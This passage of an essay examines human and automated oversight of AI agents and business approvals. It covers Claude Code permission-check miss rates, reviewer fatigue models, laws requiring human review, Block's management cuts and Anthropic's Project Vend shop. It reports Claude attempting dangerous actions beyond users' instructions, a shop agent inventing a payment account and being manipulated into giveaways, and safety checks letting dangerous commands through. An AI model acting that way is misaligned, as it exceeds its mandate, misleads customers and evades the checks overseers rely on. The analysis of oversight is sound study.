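The test also measured only how often the check missed dangerous commands, so a useless check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports both kinds of mistake for an earlier version. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond the user's instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's staff had also found these cases because someone refused the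 action or flagged it later, so the set may leave out cases that nobody noticed.

The programmer Simon Willison noted that the August result still means 11% of dangerous commands get through. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of the March version on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

Anthropic also reports some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. A model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work. The result is consistent with the controlled study, but it is weaker evidence than the size of the difference suggests.

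By December 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* described the automated check as the default starting mode for interactive sessions in recent versions of the tool. The company still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. In March it had written that the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully examined every action. The evidence is therefore stronger for replacing inattentive approval than for replacing careful review.

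The retailer can't assume that the 13.6% applies to its own claims review, because the testers were trying to finish some code and approval requests interrupted them. A clerk who reviews large claims for a living has time set aside for each one and may do much better, but the retailer has to measure her catch rate before relying on it.

### Better supervisors or more complacent ones

Some people respond to constant approval requests by supervising differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a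 question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. If experience simply made people complacent, interruptions would probably fall. But fewer interventions can also mean that the tool needs less help. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

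The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more cautious, noting that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching a dangerous action. According to the article, people interrupted to add technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had already received enough help in 7%.

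Interruptions could have risen even if nobody became more vigilant. Suppose that people, whatever their experience, interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they approve everything automatically. If automatic approval then rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, and sessions have equal numbers of turns, interruptions rise from 5% to 9%. The real rates are unknown, and a 20-point gap would be large, but the example shows that a shift to automatic approval alone could produce Anthropic's figures.

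The comparison has other weaknesses. Users who found Claude unreliable may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions, which would leave those who trusted it. The tool also required manual approval by default when Anthropic collected the data, so some of the increase may reflect people finding a setting they already wanted. On Anthropic's programming interface, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic plausibly suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, but this gives no assurance that complex tasks are reviewed well enough.

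These figures count against the idea that experienced users stop supervising. They don't show that experienced users supervise well, because nobody measured how many dangerous actions they missed. Someone may steer the work skilfully and still be complacent enough to overlook a rare, harmful command. To settle the question, researchers would have to plant such commands in unsupervised stretches of work and compare how often new and experienced users catch them.

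### Attention as a limited supply

If every request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, sending her more of them can let more errors through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this in June. In the model, the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action after *ℓ* requests is

*r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))*

where *C* is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches everything in the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points with each further request until she reaches 20% at the 65th.

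Turan combined this reviewer with an AI model that scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the reviewer, and the rest went ahead. When the threshold was too high, dangerous actions went ahead without review, and when it was too low, the reviewer tired and approved them. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent her 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when she reviewed everything. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent her 72% and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when she reviewed everything.

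Turan says this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. One person labelled the 125 actions, which were deliberately chosen to be difficult. Anthropic's testers did get worse as requests accumulated, which supports the direction of the effect, but they started at about 17%, not Turan's 100%.

The same curve shows what share of the errors a filter must capture to help the retailer. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 gets 60 large claims in a day. If she reviews them all, she catches an average of 79% of the errors. If software picks out 30 claims for her, she catches 99% of the errors in those. She then catches 89% of the day's errors if the 30 claims contain 90% of them, but only 69% if they contain 70%, which is worse than reviewing the full queue. The filter in this example has to capture about 80% of the errors before it helps.

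### When a review is worth its cost

On the earlier illustrative figures, the agent's errors cost an average of £90 per large claim (6% of £1,500), and running it costs 10p. If a reviewer who costs £15 a claim catches a share *c* of the errors, the expected cost is

*£0.10 + £15 + £90 × (1 − c)*

This is lower than the £90.10 for the agent alone if *c* is above about 17%, the one error in six mentioned earlier. But a person deciding alone costs only £60 a claim, and the agent and reviewer together cost less than that only if *c* is above about 50%.

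A catch rate between these two figures could easily mislead the retailer. At 30%, for example, the reviewed agent costs £78.10 a claim. A manager who compares this with the unreviewed agent will see a saving of £12, but the retailer would save a further £18.10 by giving the claim to a person instead of the agent. At the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers achieved, the cost would be £92.86, which is more than it would be without review.

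These sums leave out wrongful overrides, in which the reviewer overturns a correct decision. If she overturned 1% of the agent's correct decisions, and each wrongful override also cost £1,500, she would add £14.10 to the average cost of a claim. The required catch rates would then rise to about 32% and 66%. A reviewer who refuses a lot of claims to look vigilant can therefore cost more than she saves.

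The agent's error rate may also differ between claims, which an average doesn't show. Suppose that the agent wrongly decides 15% of claims in one third of large claims, perhaps those without a clear photograph, and 1.5% in the rest. Leaving wrongful overrides aside again, a £15 review is worth its cost in the risky third if the reviewer catches 7% of the errors, but in the other two-thirds she would have to catch 67%. The retailer would do better to give her more time for the risky claims than to spread her time evenly.

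As the agent improves, the case for reviewing every claim weakens. If its error rate on large claims fell to 2%, the reviewer would need to catch half its errors to justify her £15, and at 1% she would need to catch all of them.

### Laws that depend on a human reviewer

A firm can test a reviewer and change the arrangement if she misses too many errors. Many laws require a person to be involved but don't require any such test. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, criticised this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (first posted 2021, revised 2022).

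Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, partly because of automation bias. Green also argued that, by assuming people can do it, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which showing people an algorithm's risk score in pretrial cases sometimes widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

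He proposes institutional oversight instead of relying on the individual reviewer. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have a democratic say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

People do sometimes catch a machine's errors, and Green himself discusses an example. In a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, staff at a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. But they also had the caller's account and other records to judge from, which a person who sees only an AI's recommendation would lack. The study is therefore poor support for a law that requires a reviewer without specifying what she gets to see.

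Gaube and colleagues reply more constructively. They accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They think an organisation has to assign oversight deliberately, train people for it and divide it between those who check single outputs and those who look for wider problems. They define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. This concedes a good deal to Green, because a policy that only requires a person to be present can't meet that definition.

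Green and Anthropic still disagree about what to do when nobody knows whether oversight works. Green would make the agency prove that it works before using the algorithm. Anthropic also objects to rules that make people approve every action, but it says regulators should ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively and avoid prescribing particular forms of involvement. That leaves companies more room to deploy first and gather evidence later, which suits Anthropic because it sells agents. For decisions that could do serious and irreversible harm, it is safer to require proof first, as Green proposes.

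A customer accused of fraud may deserve to be heard by a person, even if that person catches few errors, so the criticism doesn't show that people should be removed from these decisions. But a law that protects her right to be heard needs different evidence to justify it than a law that relies on a reviewer to make an algorithm safe.

### Remedies for weak review

Reducing the number of requests is the most obvious remedy and has some support from Anthropic's data and Turan's model. This depends on a reliable way to choose which requests to drop. A firm that uses a second AI to choose should have people check a random sample of the requests it passes, because they would otherwise see only the ones it flagged as suspicious.

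Giving reviewers more context is also promising, though the evidence is less direct. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, perhaps because a plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve. The hotline staff had information of their own. The retailer could show the clerk the original photograph, the delivery record and the customer's earlier claims next to the agent's decision, so that the clerk can compare them. An explanation written by the agent may be a weaker substitute, as the diagram in the Milan experiment was.

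Reviewers can also form a view before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people, alongside designs that made them wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice compared with showing them the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking. A firm that adopts the practice should expect complaints, and some staff may look for ways round it.

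On ordinary claims, having a clerk decide first would lose the saving from delegation. On large ones, a review already costs as much as a fresh decision, so the retailer could have the person and the agent decide separately. Suppose each claim is either paid or refused and their mistakes are unrelated. If the person is wrong on 3% of claims and the agent on 6%, they disagree on about 8.6% and are both wrong on about 0.2%. If a colleague then reviews each disagreement for another £15 and settles nine in ten correctly, the whole process costs about £32 a claim, against £60 for the person alone. The saving shrinks if the same misleading photograph fools both the person and the agent, or if the colleague tends to agree with the agent.

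None of this helps a reviewer who can't act on what she finds. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an argument that an overseer is effective only if she has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about the case), self-control and fitting intentions (she wants to prevent the harm). A clerk with a target of 90 claims an hour may lack all four by the afternoon.

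Her manager's reaction to false alarms matters too. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, told TechTarget that reviewers need the authority to stop a decision without penalty, because nobody will stop one if it counts against them. If a clerk holds up a £1,500 refund for a day and the claim proves genuine, Ms Marsh should apologise to the customer and leave the delay out of the clerk's performance review.

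## Removing approvals and management layers

If the retailer measures its reviewers' catch rates, it will probably find approvals that stop almost nothing. These approvals, and the managers who give them, may still serve purposes that a catch rate doesn't measure, so removing the approvals may not be the easy saving it appears to be.

### Examining an existing control

Before a firm removes a control, it should find out what the control does. An approval or a layer of management may pass on information, catch errors, make someone responsible, settle conflicts between departments, train people, or protect someone from blame. Many do several of these things, though the written procedure lists only one. To find the rest, the firm can ask the people who request an approval and those who act on it what they would have to do differently if it stopped.

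The firm should then count how often the control changes an outcome, and whether the change was an improvement. A low count doesn't show that the control is useless, because an approval can also deter people. An employee who knows that finance reads every expense claim may never submit a doubtful one, so finance has few to refuse. The firm can test for deterrence by suspending the approval for some randomly chosen employees and telling them. If it doesn't tell them, they will behave as if finance were still reading their claims, and the firm will learn only how many bad claims finance was catching.

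The firm also has to work out what could replace each control it removes. AI is a good candidate for passing on information and catching some errors. But it can't be held accountable for a decision, as Schmitz and Bryson argued, and two departments in a dispute need a person whose ruling both will accept. If a clerk seeks approval mainly because she fears punishment, and the firm abolishes the approval but still punishes mistakes, she will probably start copying her manager into every email.

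Counting only the errors it stops, an approval is worth

*N × (s × L × (1 − d) − k)*

a month. Here *N* is the number of cases, *s* is the share of cases in which the approver correctly stops an error, *L* is the loss per error, and *d* is the share of those errors that another check would catch anyway. The cost of each approval, including any delay, is *k*. If the result is negative, the approval has to justify itself through its other work. The firm can then delete it, replace it with something that does that work better, or keep it.

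### Three approvals at the retailer

Suppose the retailer examines three approvals, again with illustrative figures.

| Approval | Cases a month | Outcomes changed | Other work it does | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance countersigns each £20 goodwill voucher that a clerk offers | 1,200 | 6 | May deter clerks from giving vouchers to friends | Delete |
| The operations manager approves the weekly report on faulty products before buyers see it | 4 | 0 | Carries information and settles who pays for bad stock | Replace |
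| Ms Marsh hears the customer before the retailer closes an account for suspected fraud | 30 | 2 | Gives the customer a hearing, fixes responsibility and trains clerks | Keep |

If countersigning a voucher takes £2 of staff time, finance spends £2,400 a month to save £120. To cover the other £2,280, countersigning would also have to deter clerks from issuing 114 undeserved vouchers a month, almost 10% of the total. That seems unlikely, since the voucher system already caps what each clerk can give away. The retailer can check by dropping the approval for half its clerks and comparing the two groups.

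Buyers wait three days for the fault report while the retailer's operations manager tidies its wording, though he never changes a number. An AI agent could send each buyer the figures for her own products every evening. However, the operations manager also decides whose budget pays when a buyer blames the warehouse for broken jars and the warehouse blames her supplier. He does this while approving the report, so nobody thinks of it as a separate job. If the retailer only automates the report, the two sides will go on arguing, so it also has to name him as the person who settles such disputes, whether or not he sees the report.

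Ms Marsh's approval costs £600 a month, at £20 of her time per case, but saves only £300 if each wrongly closed account would lose the retailer £150 in trade. The retailer should keep it anyway, because it owes the customer a hearing. That reason holds only as long as Ms Marsh actually reads the file and listens to the customer.

### The argument that layers exist to carry information

Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha, of the venture capital firm Sequoia, want to go well beyond removing individual approvals and do without permanent middle management. In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, they argue that large organisations need layers because human attention is limited and one leader can manage only three to eight people. Each layer, however, slows down the information passing through it. They trace this arrangement from the Roman army through the American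 railroads of the 1850s to the modern company. Firms that tried to work without it, such as the games company Valve and the shoe retailer Zappos, struggled to grow or lost staff. Dorsey and Botha conclude that, before AI, no other way of routing information was powerful enough to replace hierarchy.

Block's employees work remotely, so they leave a written record of most decisions, plans and problems. Dorsey and Botha want AI to turn these records into a continuously updated "world model" of the company, which would show anyone what colleagues are building and what is holding them up. A second model, based on transactions, would cover customers, since people lie in surveys but not when they spend. In one example, the system detects that a restaurant is heading for a seasonal cash shortage. Without a product manager deciding to create the loan, it puts together short-term credit with a suitable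 repayment schedule and offers it before the owner has looked for a loan.

People would still make the decisions that the model "shouldn't make on its own", especially those that involve ethics, novel situations or mistakes that could destroy the company. They would have three roles. Individual contributors build and run the systems. Directly responsible individuals own a problem that involves several teams, such as merchants leaving in one part of the market. They might own it for 90 days, with full authority to draw on other teams. Player-coaches do technical work and develop the people around them.

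The argument about information is good. If a manager spends most of the week passing on what one group told another, AI can do that faster and without garbling it at each step. But managers did more than this, as Dorsey and Botha concede with their three roles. They give coaching to the player-coaches, and strategy and priorities to the directly responsible individuals, but they are much vaguer about who catches errors. In the restaurant example, somebody has to notice if the loan was a bad idea, and the essay mentions only compliance and performance targets for the underlying lending service.

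Leaving novel situations to people also requires someone to recognise them as novel. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that statistical models perform better in common situations at the expense of rare ones, and may give no signal when a situation is rare. A branch manager may also handle unusual cases badly, but tends to know that they are unusual.

### What has happened at Block

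Block had already made its largest cuts when the essay appeared on 31 March 2026. *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the company laid off 4,000 people in February, about 40% of its workforce. Dorsey credited AI tools combined with "smaller and flatter teams". Amrita Ahuja, the finance chief, told Fortune (2026) that productivity per engineer had risen 40% since September, and that staff had built one risk model, which used to take a quarter, in a fraction of that time.

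Many people doubted that AI was the main reason for Block's cuts. The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* points out that the workforce had grown from 3,900 at the end of 2019 to 12,500 at the end of 2022, and that Block had capped its headcount in 2023. Dorsey admitted to overhiring and to building separate company structures for Square, its merchant business, and Cash App, its consumer app. According to Futurism's *Jack Dorsey Isn't Telling the Real Story About Block's AI Layoffs*, Aaron Zamost, a former head of communications at Square, called the cuts standard cost management, though he also thought that nobody, including Block, really knew.

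Block was already flattening its management in March 2025, when it dismissed 931 people, 80 of them managers, and reassigned another 193 employees to remove middle layers, according to Bug's Croatian report *Jack Dorsey otpustio blizu tisuću radnika*. Dorsey denied at the time that AI was replacing anyone.

Since the essay, Block has done well by most of its own measures. Dorsey said in August that it was shipping products faster (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). In the third quarter, gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier to $3.2 billion, while spending on product development fell 11% (Observer, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey Takes A.I. Tools to Market*). Gross profit had been growing at 24% in the last quarter before the cuts, so Block kept up roughly the same growth with far fewer people. That is impressive, but these figures give no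 sign that removing managers made it grow faster.

Block's adjusted operating income, which leaves out some costs, rose 92% in the third quarter, but its operating income under standard American accounting rules rose 5%, according to the German investor article *Block Quartalszahlen* (2026).

Block's losses on loans and other sums owed by customers deserve more attention than they have had, because this kind of figure would get worse if a lender had removed people who were catching errors. The losses rose 65.6% to $601.7 million in the third quarter, according to The Business Times' *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026), while *Block Quartalszahlen* reports 40% growth in consumer lending. Ahuja described repayment rates on Cash App's loans as strong. Losses can outpace lending for many reasons, such as a move into riskier loans, and nothing published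 connects these losses to the staff cuts.

Block began another round of job cuts in November, although Dorsey had said in February that he preferred one big cut to repeated rounds. Aaj Tak's *ब्लॉक में फिर छंटनी, अमेरिकी कर्मचारियों को मिलेगी $5,000 की मदद*, a Hindi article relaying Business Insider's reporting, lists customer operations and risk operations among the teams likely to lose jobs. The number of people affected was unclear.

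Block shows that a payments company can cut about two-fifths of its staff and keep growing for at least two quarters. This is poor evidence for the essay's theory, because the company cut duplicated teams and surplus staff at the same time as managers. Block hasn't published the information needed to test the theory: how the remaining staff settle disputes, how long decisions take, and how often the AI's picture of the company is wrong.

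### What managers did besides passing on information

In *AI agents need middle managers too*, Kai-Fu Lee recalls that Google got rid of its managers in the early 2000s, long before AI agents. Its co-founder Larry Page was soon overwhelmed by expense reports and personnel disputes, and the company brought the managers back within a few months. Lee later relied on several layers of managers when he ran Google's business in China.

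Once the managers had gone, Page was the next person up, so he had to approve the expenses and settle the disputes. His trouble had little to do with information. An AI agent could probably handle most of those expense reports today, but it would be much harder to get two engineers to accept its ruling on which of them had behaved badly.

Lee does think firms should change how they use managers, and he expects shorter chains of command, with some managers becoming directly responsible individuals. At 01.AI, the AI company he now heads, he uses a system connected to all the company's records and communications. It once showed that two teams had spent three months building the same feature without their managers noticing. But he objects to removing management layers too quickly, because he thinks this weakens coordination, exhausts executives and loses what experienced managers know about why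 earlier plans failed.

Older data on large firms suggest that a company can remove management layers without giving up control at the top. Rajan and Wulf's *The Flattening Firm* (2006) used records of managers' jobs and reporting lines at more than 300 large American companies. It found that between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell. Wulf's *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised* (2012) found that flattened firms can have more control and decision-making at the top, because the chief executive gets more involved. Amazon presented its 14,000 corporate job cuts in 2025 as an attack on bureaucracy, but they may or may not reduce control at the top.

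The loss of training takes longest to appear. A clerk at the retailer used to handle thousands of small claims before anyone trusted her with a £1,500 dining set, and the supervisor who corrected her early mistakes had learned the same way. Once the agent takes the small claims, a new clerk meets her first large one with little practice. The retailer won't notice this in the first year, because the people deciding large claims will still be those who trained under the old arrangement. To give new clerks practice, the retailer could have each of them decide a few hundred ordinary claims, with a colleague to review them. On the earlier figures, a person costs £3.30 more per claim than the agent, so 300 claims would cost about £1,000 per clerk, plus the colleague's time. That is cheap if the clerk learns to judge large claims, though anyone who counts only refunds will see it as waste.

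### A shop run by an AI

Anthropic has tried starting with very few procedures and adding them later. In *Project Vend* (June 2025), a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, while staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work.

The shop lost money. Claudius bought heavy metal cubes as a novelty and sold them for less than they cost. Employees talked it into giving discounts and sometimes into giving things away. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, saying only that it would keep the request in mind.

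In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius got newer models and better tools, including stock records that showed what it had paid for each item. A new procedure also required it to research prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Its prices and delivery times increased but became realistic, and money-losing weeks became rare. Anthropic concluded that bureaucracy matters because procedures and checklists provide a kind of institutional memory. Weber had made a similar point when he praised an office's knowledge of its files.

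Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which worked much less well. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour granted Claudius's requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds and store credits went up. Anthropic suspected that the shop had become profitable despite Seymour. Both agents ran on Claude, so Seymour was probably inclined to be generous for the same reasons as Claudius.

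The models, tools and procedures all changed together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the procedures. This was also one small shop whose customers enjoyed playing tricks on it. Still, the difference between the two controls makes sense, because the checklist made Claudius look up facts that it would otherwise have guessed, whereas the new layer of management mostly added a second approval from someone who knew no more than the first approver. A firm that removed all "bureaucracy" would lose useful controls like the checklist along with the redundant approvals.

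### Whether faster work becomes more output

People who want to remove approvals often point out that AI has made the rest of the work faster. The best evidence on this comes from software, where companies keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

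The company came close to doubling in the tenth month. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for changes over the same months among developers whose use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and kept rising as they gained experience. The code changes also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The company also gave them unlimited access to the tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper limit than an average.

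The bottleneck moved to review. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes, and automated tools were soon reviewing more changes than people were. The people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment, which looks a lot like approval fatigue.

A simple queueing model shows why doubling a reviewer's load lengthens waits so much. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* a day, and she can handle an average of *μ* a day, each change spends about 1/(*μ* − *λ*) days with her. Suppose she can handle 10 a day. When 4.5 arrive each day, authors wait about a fifth of a day for an answer. When 9 arrive, they wait a full day, more than five times as long, even though she can still just keep up. Her colleagues will press her to hurry or bypass her review.

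Some firms have stopped asking people to review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers insist that a person have the final say over every change. In open-source projects, review seems to be disappearing without any such policy. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes that a person wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than the project's core members.

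A study by He and colleagues provides some support for letting go of control. While people reviewed less, the share of changes that developers had to reverse stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes. If human review had been catching many serious errors, both figures would probably have risen. But they count only the mistakes that someone noticed, and a security weakness can sit in the code for years. Review also teaches developers about parts of the system they didn't write, and a count of reversed changes doesn't measure whether they still learn that.

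More code doesn't necessarily mean more software for people to use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. So some of the extra work must be getting stuck or wasted before release. The download figures are harder to interpret, because more programs may be competing for the same users.

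Company-wide figures show a similar gap. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profit before interest and tax was flat at 37%. The survey records what managers believe, and McKinsey advises firms on AI, but that would give it a reason to prefer a rising number.

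Suppose the retailer takes 20 days to produce a new product page, 5 for writing it and 15 waiting for the buyer, the brand team and the lawyers to approve it. If AI cuts the writing to half a day, the page still takes 15.5 days. If the retailer instead cuts the waiting to 3 days, the page takes 8. With both changes it takes 3.5. This is the best practical argument for removing approvals, since the retailer can't get most of the benefit of AI until it cuts the waiting. It could do that without removing all three approvals, by running them at the same time or having the lawyers check only pages that make a health or safety claim.

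### How AI can add to bureaucracy

AI can also make control so easy that organisations want more of it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, language models are very good at organisational boilerplate, such as explaining how an activity contributes to the organisation's goals. Until recently, the effort of writing such documents put some limit on how many a head office could demand. If a written justification takes 40 minutes, 100 of them a month take about 67 hours. If AI reduces that to 4 minutes, staff can produce 1,000 in the same time, and somebody will be tempted to ask for them. The justifications will also be less useful, because a manager who had to spend 40 minutes defending a purchase might decide that she didn't need it, whereas with AI she can quickly produce a defence of any purchase she likes.

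In *What's old is new*, Heidelberg (2024) goes much further and argues that AI perfects bureaucracy instead of freeing society from it. Block's removal of managers can fit this argument, because bureaucratic control consists of records as well as layers of management, and Block is adding records while it removes layers. Dorsey and Botha's world model works only if employees leave a record of everything they do. According to PYMNTS's *Dorsey's Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026), Buzz, the workspace that Block released in July 2026 for people and AI agents, logs every action by an agent under that agent's own identity. This is a sensible precaution with agents, but it also adds to the records.

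The records can also mislead the people at the top. Futurism's *Block Heads* reports that Dorsey has AI summarise his employees' emails. Employees who know this have a reason to write with the summary in mind. The Knight essay compares this with Chinese officials who manipulated economic statistics because their superiors judged them by those figures, and it predicts similar manipulation if superiors turn to AI-written reports. A middle manager who has visited the team can sometimes tell that a cheerful report is wrong. Dorsey and Botha's argument is stronger for data about customers, since few people will take out a loan just to change what Block's data shows.

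### Monitoring and employees' trust

Whether this damages employees' trust depends partly on how they interpret it. In *Your AI strategy has a trust problem, not a tooling problem*, Verna argues that employees see approval cycles and strict hierarchies as signs that the company doesn't trust them, and that AI will achieve little until they can act on what they know. Verna works at Lovable, an AI company, and bases her argument on experience rather than data. She isn't sure how an established company would make the change, but suggests trying it on one team first.

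An older experiment supports her point about the message that control sends. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld paired people as employer and worker. The worker decided how much to give the employer at his own expense, and the employer could leave the choice to him or impose a low minimum. Most workers gave less when the employer imposed the minimum, and many took it as a sign of distrust. The participants were strangers playing for small sums, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real job.

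Monitoring by AI seems to provoke more resistance than monitoring by people. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) asked participants to think of ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or a supposed AI system watched and told them to try harder. More than 30% of those monitored by the AI criticised the surveillance, compared with about 7% of those monitored by a person. The AI-monitored group also produced fewer ideas. Resistance shrank when the researchers presented the monitoring as a way to help people improve.

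There is also little evidence that monitoring makes people work better. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples and found no improvement in performance and slightly more stress, although employees had better attitudes where the monitoring was open and less intrusive. Most of those studies predate generative AI, and they mainly measured performance, stress and attitudes to work. It is reasonable to infer from them that monitored employees would trust their employer less, but few researchers have measured this directly.

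The retailer will face this problem with its record of clerks' overrides. If the clerks believe the retailer will use the record to decide who loses their job next, their safest choice is to stop overruling the agent, and the retailer will lose both the corrections and the data. It should tell them what it will use the record for before it starts collecting it, and keep to that in the next round of cuts.

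## Noticing that oversight has lapsed and taking authority back

If the retailer's clerks stop overruling the agent because they fear for their jobs, its records will look much as they did before. Each large claim will still carry a clerk's name and the time she approved it. Oversight can lapse this way without any change in procedure, so Ms Marsh has to look for the signs. She also needs to decide, before she discovers a problem, how she would take decisions back from the agent.

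### Signs that nobody is checking

Most firms already keep many of the records they need, or could start keeping them cheaply. At the retailer, these signs are worth following:

| Sign | What to measure | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews take seconds | Share of large claims approved faster than anyone could open the photograph and the delivery record | The clerk had already read the file |
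| Overrides fall to nearly zero | Share of large claims on which each clerk overrules the agent | The agent has improved |
| Referrals stop | Claims the agent sends upwards each week, by reason | Fewer unusual claims came in |
| Nobody reads the logs | Share of alerts that a person opened, and how soon | Another team reads a copy |
| Staff can no longer do the task unaided | Clerks' error rate on claims they decide without seeing the agent's answer | The claims have become harder |

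A low override rate means little until the retailer compares it with an independent estimate of the agent's errors. If the agent is wrong on 6% of large claims and clerks overrule it on 0.5%, they catch at most one error in twelve. If the agent's error rate has fallen to 0.5%, clerks with the same override rate could be catching every error.

A fall in referrals can be a warning sign, but staff may welcome it because it means less work. Suppose the agent referred 400 claims a month in the spring because a necessary fact was missing, and only 40 in the month after a software update. Customers are unlikely to have suddenly started sending complete information, so the agent has probably stopped referring incomplete claims as its mandate requires.

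Review times are much less useful once clerks learn that someone is tracking them. A clerk who must spend two minutes on each claim can leave it open while she answers her email. Fern Halper, an industry analyst quoted by TechTarget, distinguishes people who reason about the work from people who look at the output and click "approve", and a log of approvals doesn't show which kind of reviewer made them. She also warns that reviewers may lose their knowledge of the process they are supposed to validate, and none of the first four measures would detect that loss.

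### Cigna's reviews

The American health insurer Cigna is a well-known case of review times revealing a lapse in oversight. In March 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off on rejecting the mismatches in batches.

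Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software only matched codes and didn't use AI, that it covered common, low-cost procedures, and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. But a patient could still receive the bill.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 rejections take 100 hours. If reading a file properly takes two minutes, the doctors could have read 3,000 of them in that time, or 1%. Cigna's description of the software may well be right, but if so, somebody made the important decision when writing the list of accepted procedures. A fixed rule can be a reasonable way to handle cheap tests, but the doctor's signature then added almost nothing except the impression that a doctor had considered the case.

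### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The retailer can plant errors to find out how many its reviewers stop, which none of these signs shows. Ms Marsh takes a large claim whose correct outcome she knows, changes the agent's decision to a wrong one, and puts it in the queue among the real claims. The payment system has to block payment on planted claims in case a reviewer approves one. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, and Anthropic did much the same with dangerous commands in its study of 1,053 testers.

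Suppose the retailer's reviewers find 7 of 50 planted errors. Their measured catch rate is 14%, but another 50 errors might have produced a different figure. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a plausible range:

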